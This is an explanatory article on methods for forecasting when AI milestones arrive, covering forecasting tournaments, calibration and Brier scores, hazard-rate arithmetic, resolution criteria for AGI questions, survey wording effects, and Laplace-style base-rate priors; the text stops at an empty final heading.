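# Forecasting When AI Milestones Will Arrive: Base Rates, Decomposition, Scenarios, Aggregation and Scoring

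## Probability forecasts and what the forecasting tournaments found

Forecasting AI milestones means estimating when AI will first be able to do a specified task, such as writing and maintaining all of a company's software. No one knows enough to name a single year, so forecasters spread probabilities over many possible dates. Most of the evidence on how to make these probabilities accurate comes from a series of large tournaments on forecasting world politics, which the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015.

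A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a deadline, such as a 30 percent chance that a bill will become law by 1 June. Forecasts made in words are easily misread. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount how in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30 percent chance of toppling Fidel Castro, then wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took that to mean the odds were good. To measure how much accuracy is lost through vagueness, the researchers rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from the tournaments to low, medium or high. The average error rose by about 12 percent.

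A forecaster usually starts from a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. A commuter whose train ran late on 12 of the last 60 working mornings can start from a 20 percent chance of a late train tomorrow. Those 60 mornings are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. If snow is falling, last winter's ten snowy mornings may be a better reference class, and if the train ran late on six of them, the base rate is 60 percent. The snowy mornings are more like tomorrow, but there are far fewer of them, and the commuter has to use judgment to choose between the two classes.

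Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 70 percent if rain falls on about 70 of the 100 days given a 70 percent chance of rain. One day's weather is almost no evidence either way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes someone who only ever answers 60 or 40 percent. Such a person can be perfectly calibrated and still tell you very little, because they lack discrimination, the skill of giving much higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

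### The tournaments of 2011 to 2015

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the contests. Five research teams entered, and each recruited its own forecasters and chose how to combine their answers. According to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the teams sent their forecasts every day to an independent evaluator, who scored them once the outcomes were known and compared them with the plain average of a separate group of forecasters. IARPA considered it ambitious to beat that average by 20 percent in the first year and 50 percent in the fourth. By Tetlock's account, his own team, the Good Judgment Project, passed the fourth-year target in the first year. Collins notes in *Better forecasting* that the team's lead was so large that IARPA dropped the other teams after two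 years.

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the project beat the simple average of its own untrained, solitary forecasters by 60 percent and the other teams by 40 percent. These percentages refer to the Brier score, a penalty based on the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. The tournament's version ran from 0 (perfect) to 2, and a forecaster who answered 50 percent to every yes-or-no question would get 0.5.

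They also report that the project's best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of all daily forecasts. That is less impressive than it sounds, because Tetlock says the status quo held about 70 percent of the time in the last season, so always betting on no change would have been right roughly that often. The project's margin over the rival teams is a better measure of skill, since those teams faced the same questions.

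### What made the forecasts better

The Good Judgment Project competed in a forecasting tournament and ran an experiment on its own forecasters. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe a first season with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone or with others. Everyone who answered enough questions got the same small payment whatever their accuracy, so people competed for a place on the leader board.

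The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for reference classes, average their estimates when they had several, and watch for overconfidence. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the effect through all four seasons of the tournament and found that trained forecasters scored between 6 and 12 percent better than untrained ones. That is a large advantage for such short training, and it lasted for most of a year.

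In the final season, trained forecasters also ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Using comparison classes, the training's name for reference classes, was the only principle associated with significantly better accuracy. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a review for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) raises the fair concern that questions with an obvious reference class may simply be easier.

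Teamwork gave a boost of about the same size, which Tetlock and colleagues estimated at roughly 10 percent. Team members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. On these questions, sharing information helped more than keeping people apart. There had been a reasonable case for keeping them apart before the experiment, because independent errors tend to cancel when averaged.

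After the first season, the project named its most accurate 2 percent of forecasters, sixty people, "superforecasters" and put them into five teams of twelve. As a group, they were no less accurate in the second season, even though the obvious prediction was that their luck would not last. The table gives average Brier scores for that season from Mellers and colleagues, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

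| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In their first week on a question, the superforecasters were about as accurate as untrained individuals were in their last week. It is unclear how much of this was due to talent. Kokotajlo reports that about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, far more than would be expected from luck alone. But the elite teams also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and they had the title of superforecaster to live up to. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they had not yet tested how the same people would have done without the label.

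The largest single gain came from the statistical method for combining forecasts. The project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the combined figure further from 50 percent, for instance from 70 to 85. It made this last adjustment because each forecaster holds only part of the available information, and someone who held all of it would be more confident. Tetlock and colleagues credit the method with a further 35 percent gain over plain averaging. However, one expert told Kokotajlo that later data made the success of the last adjustment look like a fluke.

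A single outcome proves little about any of these methods. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of December. The best forecasters began near 20 percent, the base rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their figure as the weeks passed without incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as a yes. Trained teams, whose advantage appears only over many questions, scored worse on this one (1.44) than untrained people working alone (1.31).

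### What the questions were like

Forecasters typically judged questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012, or whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a given date. In the first two seasons, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, with a range of 2 to 418. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that such data cannot describe accuracy over several years.

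According to a superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed, the organisers also avoided questions that were too easy or too hard, and picked ones to which a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 percent. This makes sense in a contest, because a question that everyone answers correctly can't separate good forecasters from bad ones. But it makes the results much weaker evidence about whether people can tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent chance, a difference that matters a good deal for distant events.

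### From a yearly chance to a date

A timeline forecast gives a probability for every deadline, whereas a tournament question covers only one. For example, a forecaster might give a 10 percent chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2028, 40 percent by the end of 2032 and 65 percent by the end of 2040. These probabilities are cumulative, meaning each one includes all earlier dates, so the chance of arrival from 2029 to 2032 is 40 minus 10, or 30 percent. The probabilities can never fall as the deadline moves later, and they need not reach 100 percent, since the milestone may never arrive. The median is the date at which they pass 50 percent, and it is often the only part of the forecast that people quote.

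One way to build such a forecast starts from the hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Call it *h* and suppose for now that it stays the same every year. The chance of getting through the first year without the event is 1 − *h*. Getting through two years without it has probability (1 − *h*) × (1 − *h*), and getting through *T* years has probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance that the event has happened by then is whatever remains:

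P(within *T* years) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

With a hazard of 3 percent a year, the chance that the event has not happened after ten years is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 0.74, so the chance that it happens within ten years is about 26 percent. Adding 3 percent ten times gives 30 percent, which is too high because it counts the later years even in cases where the event has already happened. The median arrival time falls in the 23rd year. With a hazard of 1 percent, the ten-year chance drops to just under 10 percent, so a small disagreement about the yearly hazard leads to a large disagreement about the decade.

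The formula also helps forecasters avoid the common mistake of failing to adjust for a question's time span. Collins notes that ordinary forecasters in the tournaments gave roughly the same probability whether a question allowed six months or twelve, while the better ones adjusted for the extra time. If a fatal clash at sea has a 20 percent chance of happening in four months, and the risk stays level, the chance over a full year is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent.

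A constant hazard suits events like those clashes better than it suits a technology under active development. When the hazard changes, the forecaster multiplies together each year's chance of non-arrival and subtracts the result from one. If the hazard is 1 percent in the first year and rises by one percentage point a year to 10 percent in the tenth, the chance of arrival within the decade is about 43 percent. The technology is then about six times as likely to arrive in the tenth year as in the first, whereas with a constant hazard the most likely year is always the next one.

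### How a question about AI differs

The arithmetic above applies easily to a question such as "When will AI do all software engineering?", but the tournament evidence is much harder to apply.

The event may be years away, and nobody knows how many. The horizon of a ten-year forecast is nearly fifty times the average in the tournaments. Errors grew with distance even within a few months, as the table above shows, and in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, as Kokotajlo quotes him, accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Long horizons also deprive forecasters of feedback. To find the top 2 percent of forecasters, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend starting with thousands of people and at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, which rules out a question that resolves in 2036.

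The software question also has no precedent. A forecaster could count past clashes in the South China Sea, but machines have never before taken over all of software engineering. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, acknowledge that some important risks have no reference class, perhaps because they have never occurred. They also cite the reply that every event is unique in some way and that much depends on how the class is defined. The superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed guessed that it is fairly easy to predict that computing hardware will keep getting cheaper, but very hard to predict the appearance of a new technology. The software question seems to involve both kinds of prediction.

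Tournament questions had to pass what Tetlock calls the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future would be able to answer yes or no without asking what the question meant. He admits that this pushes organisers towards small, checkable events and away from the large ones that policymakers care about. A question about AI doing "all software engineering" fails the test. If a clairvoyant saw a company in 2032 where AI writes and repairs every line of code, while three engineers decide what to build and sign off each release, she still wouldn't know whether to answer yes.

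## Turning an AI milestone into a question with a definite answer

A forecaster could rewrite the software question so that the clairvoyant doesn't have to ask what it means. For example, it could ask whether, before 1 January 2033, any company with more than 1,000 employees will state in an annual report that no human wrote or edited the code it released that year. She can check the reports and answer yes or no. But this question is much narrower. A company might reach that point and never mention it, or announce it while its engineers still did most of the hard thinking.

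Resolution criteria are the written rules that settle a forecasting question. They need to specify what has to happen, by what date, and which source decides whether it happened. "Will Waymo expand to London?" specifies none of these. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* points out that the robotaxi company could issue a press release, get a testing permit or carry a paying passenger, and these might happen months apart. Two forecasters who answer 70 and 30 percent may agree entirely about Waymo's plans and differ only in which of these events they count as expansion.

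### From benchmark scores to AGI

Some AI milestones pass the clairvoyance test far more easily than others. Many of the best-documented attempts to write questions that pass it come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, of whom 119 work on policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. For many questions, panelists give a range as well as a best guess. About half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty, and half from disagreement between experts.

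A benchmark score is the easiest kind of milestone to check. In late 2025, LEAP asked for the highest accuracy that any AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026, and actual scores outpaced most of the panel's near-term forecasts. The question may still need to specify how many attempts the AI gets, or whether a company's own report of its score counts, but a sentence or two can cover these details. However, a high score on programming puzzles doesn't show that an AI can maintain a company's software.

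Contest results are just as clear, because the organisers announce a winner. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, so the question "Will an AI win the Metaculus Cup before 2027?" has an undisputed answer of yes. It is harder to tell what the win means for AI in general. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that the strongest systems come from start-ups and hobbyists, some of whom combine several companies' language models and have them debate the answer. The win might therefore owe as much to skill in combining the models as to the models themselves.

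Economic effects matter more to most people but are harder to define and measure. One LEAP question concerned the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI. Panelists saw a baseline of 2 percent, taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1 percent. The revision roughly doubled the baseline without any change in how people worked. Even a clairvoyant who could see into every US office would need to know what counts as using AI and which survey will settle the question.

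Even a careful rule can fail to match the event it stands for. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each. Under LEAP's criteria, the answer is no without a credible report of the solution from the institute. If people did part of the work, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably necessary. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance by 2040. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026. The 2027 question would still resolve as a no if the institute took until 2028 to report the proof.

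LEAP also asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier developments, from a new brand of windscreen wiper to the rise of humans. This question is closer to what people want to know than any benchmark score. Murphy and colleagues consider it inherently subjective, so they do not plan to resolve it and instead offered prizes for the best explanations.

### Who decides whether AGI has arrived

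Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. A forecast of its arrival is almost useless without a more exact definition. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and didn't define the term. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether this prediction can be graded, notes that Benaich marks his own forecasts every year. He counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. It is hard to see how he could mark "AGI 2027" without a definition.

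LEAP's definition requires that in every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available AI system can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This specifies how good the AI has to be, but nobody is going to list every task in every office job and test an AI on all of them. LEAP therefore asked whether more than half of its panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, a question a clairvoyant could answer by looking at the vote.

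The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of that majority before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median year was 2047.

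These dates are easy to misread because 2050 is the median only for futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 percent. It passes 50 percent later, when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 percent, which happens around 2057 if that probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. These results are approximate, since the 80 percent and the 2050 are medians of separate sets of answers, but they show that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the experts' confidence.

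The institute's summary also has a footnote that defines AGI as outperforming the best humans on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This is a different milestone, because it uses the best humans as the benchmark instead of the 90th percentile and has no cost limit.

An earlier question from the same institute depends on one person's judgment. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) discusses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month contest in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. One of its questions resolves on whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, affirms that AGI exists. This passes the clairvoyance test, and Bostrom has thought about the subject for longer than most. But forecasters have to predict his opinions as well as the technology, and he might change his standards, or die,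 before the deadline. A panel depends less on one person's views, but few of today's panelists will be alive to vote in the 2090s.

Metaculus, the forecasting website behind the cup, uses a checklist instead. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, open since August 2020, requires a single system to meet every criterion. The criteria include high competence in answering questions across many fields and passing a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and try to expose it as a machine. A copy of the question on Manifold, a play-money betting site, specifies that at least some humans must be able to do everything on the list.

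The question was still open in the second half of 2026, when the median forecast on Metaculus was November 2030, with a 25 percent chance by March 2028 and a 75 percent chance by October 2036. In mid-2025 the median had been July 2032. A companion question about "weakly general" AI, with easier criteria, had a median of September 2027.

A checklist is easier to verify than an opinion, but it can fail to match what people meant by the milestone. An AI might fail one unimportant item for years, or pass every test and still strike most people as limited. In a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76 percent chance that the system that meets the criteria will fall short of AGI. The market's creator will resolve it based on whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI, so the answer again depends on the kind of opinion the checklist was meant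 to replace.

The Metaculus median is almost twenty years earlier than LEAP's, but the two groups answered different questions. Metaculus forecasters are judging when one system will pass a set of tests, while LEAP's experts are judging when most of a panel will agree that AI can outdo strong professionals in every office job at a reasonable cost. Nobody has asked both groups both questions, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from greater optimism on Metaculus and how much from the difference in questions.

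### The dispute over LEAP's 23 percent

A vote can also settle which of several descriptions best fits the world. In its first survey, LEAP gave panelists three accounts of what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid one, no human freelance engineer can outperform it, and AI researchers can compress years of work into months, weeks or days. Each account also covered novels, songs, driverless cars and household robots. A capability counted only if the AI was reliable and cost no more than a professional's salary for the same time.

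LEAP then asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress at the end of 2030. The institute plans to hold the vote in December 2030, and to recruit a similar panel if this one no longer exists. On average, experts predicted that 23 percent would choose "rapid" and 28 percent "slow". But in their November 2025 white paper, Murphy and colleagues reported the predicted vote share for "rapid" as a probability, writing that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of that scenario.

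Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch, and the pseudonymous writer titotal then explained why it matters. The panelists could have been estimating the chance of rapid progress, the chance that "rapid" would be the panel's most common answer, or the share of the panel that would choose "rapid". LEAP had asked for the share, but the researchers described it in a footnote as the chance of the panel choosing "rapid" and in the main text as the chance of rapid progress.

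Even someone who reasons perfectly would give different probabilities that rapid progress will happen and that a panel will choose "rapid". In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. She thinks the panel has a 90 percent chance of choosing "rapid" if it happens and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is therefore 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 percent.

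A vote share is even further removed, because it isn't a probability. Suppose a forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate and that 23 percent of panelists will misjudge it as rapid. She should forecast a 23 percent vote share for rapid progress, even though she thinks it has no chance of happening.

To recover a probability from a vote share, you would need to know how the forecaster expects people to vote in each case. Let *p* be her probability of rapid progress, *a* the share she expects to choose "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share she expects to choose it if it doesn't. Her average expectation for the vote share, *s*, is then:

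*s* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Rearranging gives *p* = (*s* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*). LEAP collected *s* but not *a* or *b*, and the table shows how much *p* varies with *a* and *b* when *s* is 23 percent.

| Expected vote for "rapid" if it happens | Expected vote for "rapid" if it doesn't | Probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Even this assumes that the forecaster reports her mean expectation, which is the best strategy if the penalty is the squared error, as titotal says it was. If the penalty were the size of the error, she would do better to report her median. In the second row, her median would be 20 percent as long as she gave rapid progress less than a one-half chance.

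Few people would work any of this out in the middle of a long survey, and the question was more than three pages long. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later said he had misread it, and he was probably not the only one.

The institute accepted the criticism of its wording and revised the three passages, which now refer to the percentage of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It defended asking about a vote because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question about progress could never be scored. Ezra Karger, a coauthor of the white paper, added that a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what the other panelists will say. He also pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence.

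The scoring argument is a good reason to ask about the vote as well as the probability, but not to ask only about the vote. titotal suggests asking panelists first for their own probability of each scenario, then for the chance that each will be the panel's most common answer, and then for the share who would agree with them if progress were rapid. The corrected text accurately describes what LEAP asked, but we can't tell from it which question people thought they were answering, so the 23 percent is weak evidence about what experts expect.

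Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario is ambitious. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, if slowly and with some help, whereas Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covers slower futures, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If people disagree that much about whether a description fits the present, a vote on whether it fits 2030 may be hard to predict for reasons that have little to do with AI.

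### The same forecast asked for in two ways

Wording can also shift a forecast even when the milestone and the person judging it stay the same. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when machines, without help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, estimated the probability of this happening within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent.

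Both versions ask for three points on the same curve, so someone who would name 20 years for a 50 percent chance ought to answer 50 percent when asked about 20 years. But the people who gave probabilities reached a 50 percent chance 34 years after the survey, in 2057, while those who gave years reached it after 17, in 2040. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found an effect in the same direction. Nobody knows which version comes closer to what the researchers believe. The difference may arise because people take the years given in the question as a hint about how far away the event is.

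The published date of 2047 combines answers from both ways of asking the question. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Anyone comparing that date with one from another survey should first check which way the other survey asked. A single forecaster can guard against the effect by answering both ways and then working out why the answers differ.

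The survey contained an even larger gap. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every job, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. This is strange because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain the gap. Respondents to the occupations question had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and lorry driver, and then tried to think of one of the last jobs that machines would take over. This may have made full automation seem more remote. Also, only respondents to the tasks question had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

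### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

An assumption like that can change a forecast date a lot, especially when people are openly discussing a slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. A forecaster who expects governments or companies to act on such calls could give a much later date than one who ignores them, even if they agree about the technology.

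The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, used to leave unclear whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group's supplementary materials had implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had been assuming that there would be no such slowdowns. The August 2026 update gives dates for the group's main milestone, the automated coder, the point at which the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Lifland's median date is January 2030, Kokotajlo's is November 2027 and Halstead's is January 2029, all on the condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They chose this condition because they thought it more informative than guessing how much of a slowdown there would be.

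In November the group moved its dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This condition is easy to omit. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", but doesn't mention the condition. The group itself wants such a slowdown. In December, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible.

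To turn a conditional forecast into an overall one, the forecaster also needs a probability for the slowdown and a forecast for what happens if it comes:

P(by the date) = P(no slowdown) × P(by the date, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by the date, given a slowdown)

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and 10 percent if somebody does. If she puts the chance of a slowdown at 30 percent, her overall figure is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45 percent. Allowing for a slowdown takes her forecast from above 50 percent to below it, although her view of the technology hasn't changed.

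The condition in a conditional forecast must also pass the clairvoyance test. If a forecast assumes no "substantial" slowdown and an AI company holds back a model for three months while auditors examine it, the clairvoyant would have to ask whether that delay was substantial. The answer determines whether the forecast can be scored, because a conditional forecast is neither right nor wrong if its condition fails. Unless forecasters write down beforehand what would count as a substantial slowdown, they can excuse almost any missed date by pointing to a delay.

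## Base rates for an event that has never happened

Once a milestone has a definition, a forecaster would normally look up its base rate, but for AGI the result is useless. Researchers have been trying to build it since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and they have not yet succeeded. Dividing successes by attempts, as the commuter did with late trains, therefore gives a chance of zero for next year and for every year after that. The same calculation in 1902 would have given the aeroplane no chance of ever being built, a year before the Wright brothers flew one.

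Tom Davidson looked for a better number in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost, which is a stricter standard than LEAP's. He asks what someone should believe in 2021 if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much work and computing power had gone into AI and whether anyone had built AGI yet. Most of his figures give the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He chose that year so that readers could compare his figures with a 2016 forecast by the foundation's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, who had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10 percent.

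### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the event has the same unknown chance, *p*, of happening each time, and that before any observations every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

To apply this to AGI, picture a computer that draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps it secret. This number is *p*. Each year the computer draws another random number, and AGI arrives if the new number is lower than *p*. If *n* years go by without AGI, all the yearly numbers were higher than *p*, so *p* is the smallest of *n* + 1 random numbers. Each of them had the same chance of being the smallest, so the probability of *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, the probability of *n* + 1 failures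 in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that, after *n* failures, the next year will be a failure too:

P(another failure) = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The chance of success next year is the remainder, 1/(*n* + 2). *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), from the research group Epoch AI, gives an easy way to remember this, which is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before counting.

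From 1956 to the end of 2020 there were 64 years of failure, so the rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in 2021. If it doesn't, the chance for 2022 is 1 in 67, and so on. The probability that AGI doesn't arrive in any of the sixteen years from 2021 through 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 65/81. The chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/81, or about 20 percent.

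### Why the rule fails for AGI

Before the first attempt, *n* is zero and the rule gives a 1 in 2 chance of success. Anyone who had applied it at Dartmouth in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. People already knew then that ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. Davidson argues that a forecast that starts far too high will still be too high after 64 failures have lowered it.

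The early forecasts also depend on how long each trial lasts. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI within the first decade drops from 91 to 83 percent, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99 percent. The forecast changes only because the rule gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success, however short that trial is.

Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule in the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, the forum post in which Davidson announced his findings. Sempere pointed out that the choice of time unit hardly matters after a few decades. Counting the 64 years in days gives a 20.0 percent chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 19.8 percent in years. He also noted that the Dartmouth organisers were "gloriously optimistic", since they proposed that ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as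 language and abstraction in one summer. Davidson replied that the unit stops mattering only after so much time that the rule would have given a high probability of AGI arriving already. He agreed that the organisers' optimism justified a higher starting chance, but not one as high as 50 percent.

His best example concerns a forecaster who in 1956 gives a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise follows Laplace's rule. Under that rule, the chance of 64 years passing without AGI was only 1 in 65, so by 2020 she should be more than 90 percent sure that AGI is impossible, and her chance of seeing it by 2036 falls below 2 percent. If she had started with a lower chance for the first year, 1 in 100, she would be only 29 percent sure that AGI is impossible, and her forecast for 2036 would be higher, at 6.3 percent.

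### The semi-informative prior

A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering a piece of evidence. Laplace's prior contains no information about the event. Davidson calls his own prior semi-informative because it includes some general knowledge about how research tends to go, but nothing about how AI works. It has four inputs.

The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. For one-year trials, Davidson's best guess is 1/300, with a range of 1/1000 to 1/100.

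The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower that chance. Virtual successes work like the imaginary results in Epoch AI's version of Laplace's rule. With an *f* of 1/300 and one virtual success, the record starts with one success and 299 failures. If *f* is 1/100, a hundred real failures lower the yearly chance to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten, because the starting record is ten times as long and each new failure changes the estimate less. Davidson prefers between a half and one virtual success, and mostly uses one.

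The other two inputs are the start date for counting failures and the unit that defines a trial, which could be a year or some amount of research.

With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is 1 ÷ (1/*f* + *n*). Multiplying the chances of failure together produces the same chain of cancelling fractions as before, and the result is:

P(within *m* more trials) = *m* ÷ (1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1)

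With 64 failures and 16 years to go, Laplace's *f* of 1/2 gives a probability of 16/81, or 19.8 percent. An *f* of 1/300 gives 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or 4.2 percent.

If AGI doesn't arrive in the last few weeks of 2026, the record will contain 70 failures, with ten years left until the end of 2036. The chance of AGI in those ten years becomes 10 ÷ (300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 10/379, which is 2.6 percent. Laplace's rule would give 10/81, or 12 percent. Each year without AGI lowers the numerator by one but leaves the denominators unchanged, because they depend on the total number of years from 1956 to 2036.

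The forecast fell from 4.2 to 2.6 percent almost entirely because the deadline is closer. The chance for the next single year has fallen only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, and a new sixteen-year forecast, running to the end of 2042, would still be 4.2 percent. An *f* of 1/300 implies an even chance of success within 299 years, so six more failures lower the yearly chance only slightly.

### Counting effort instead of years

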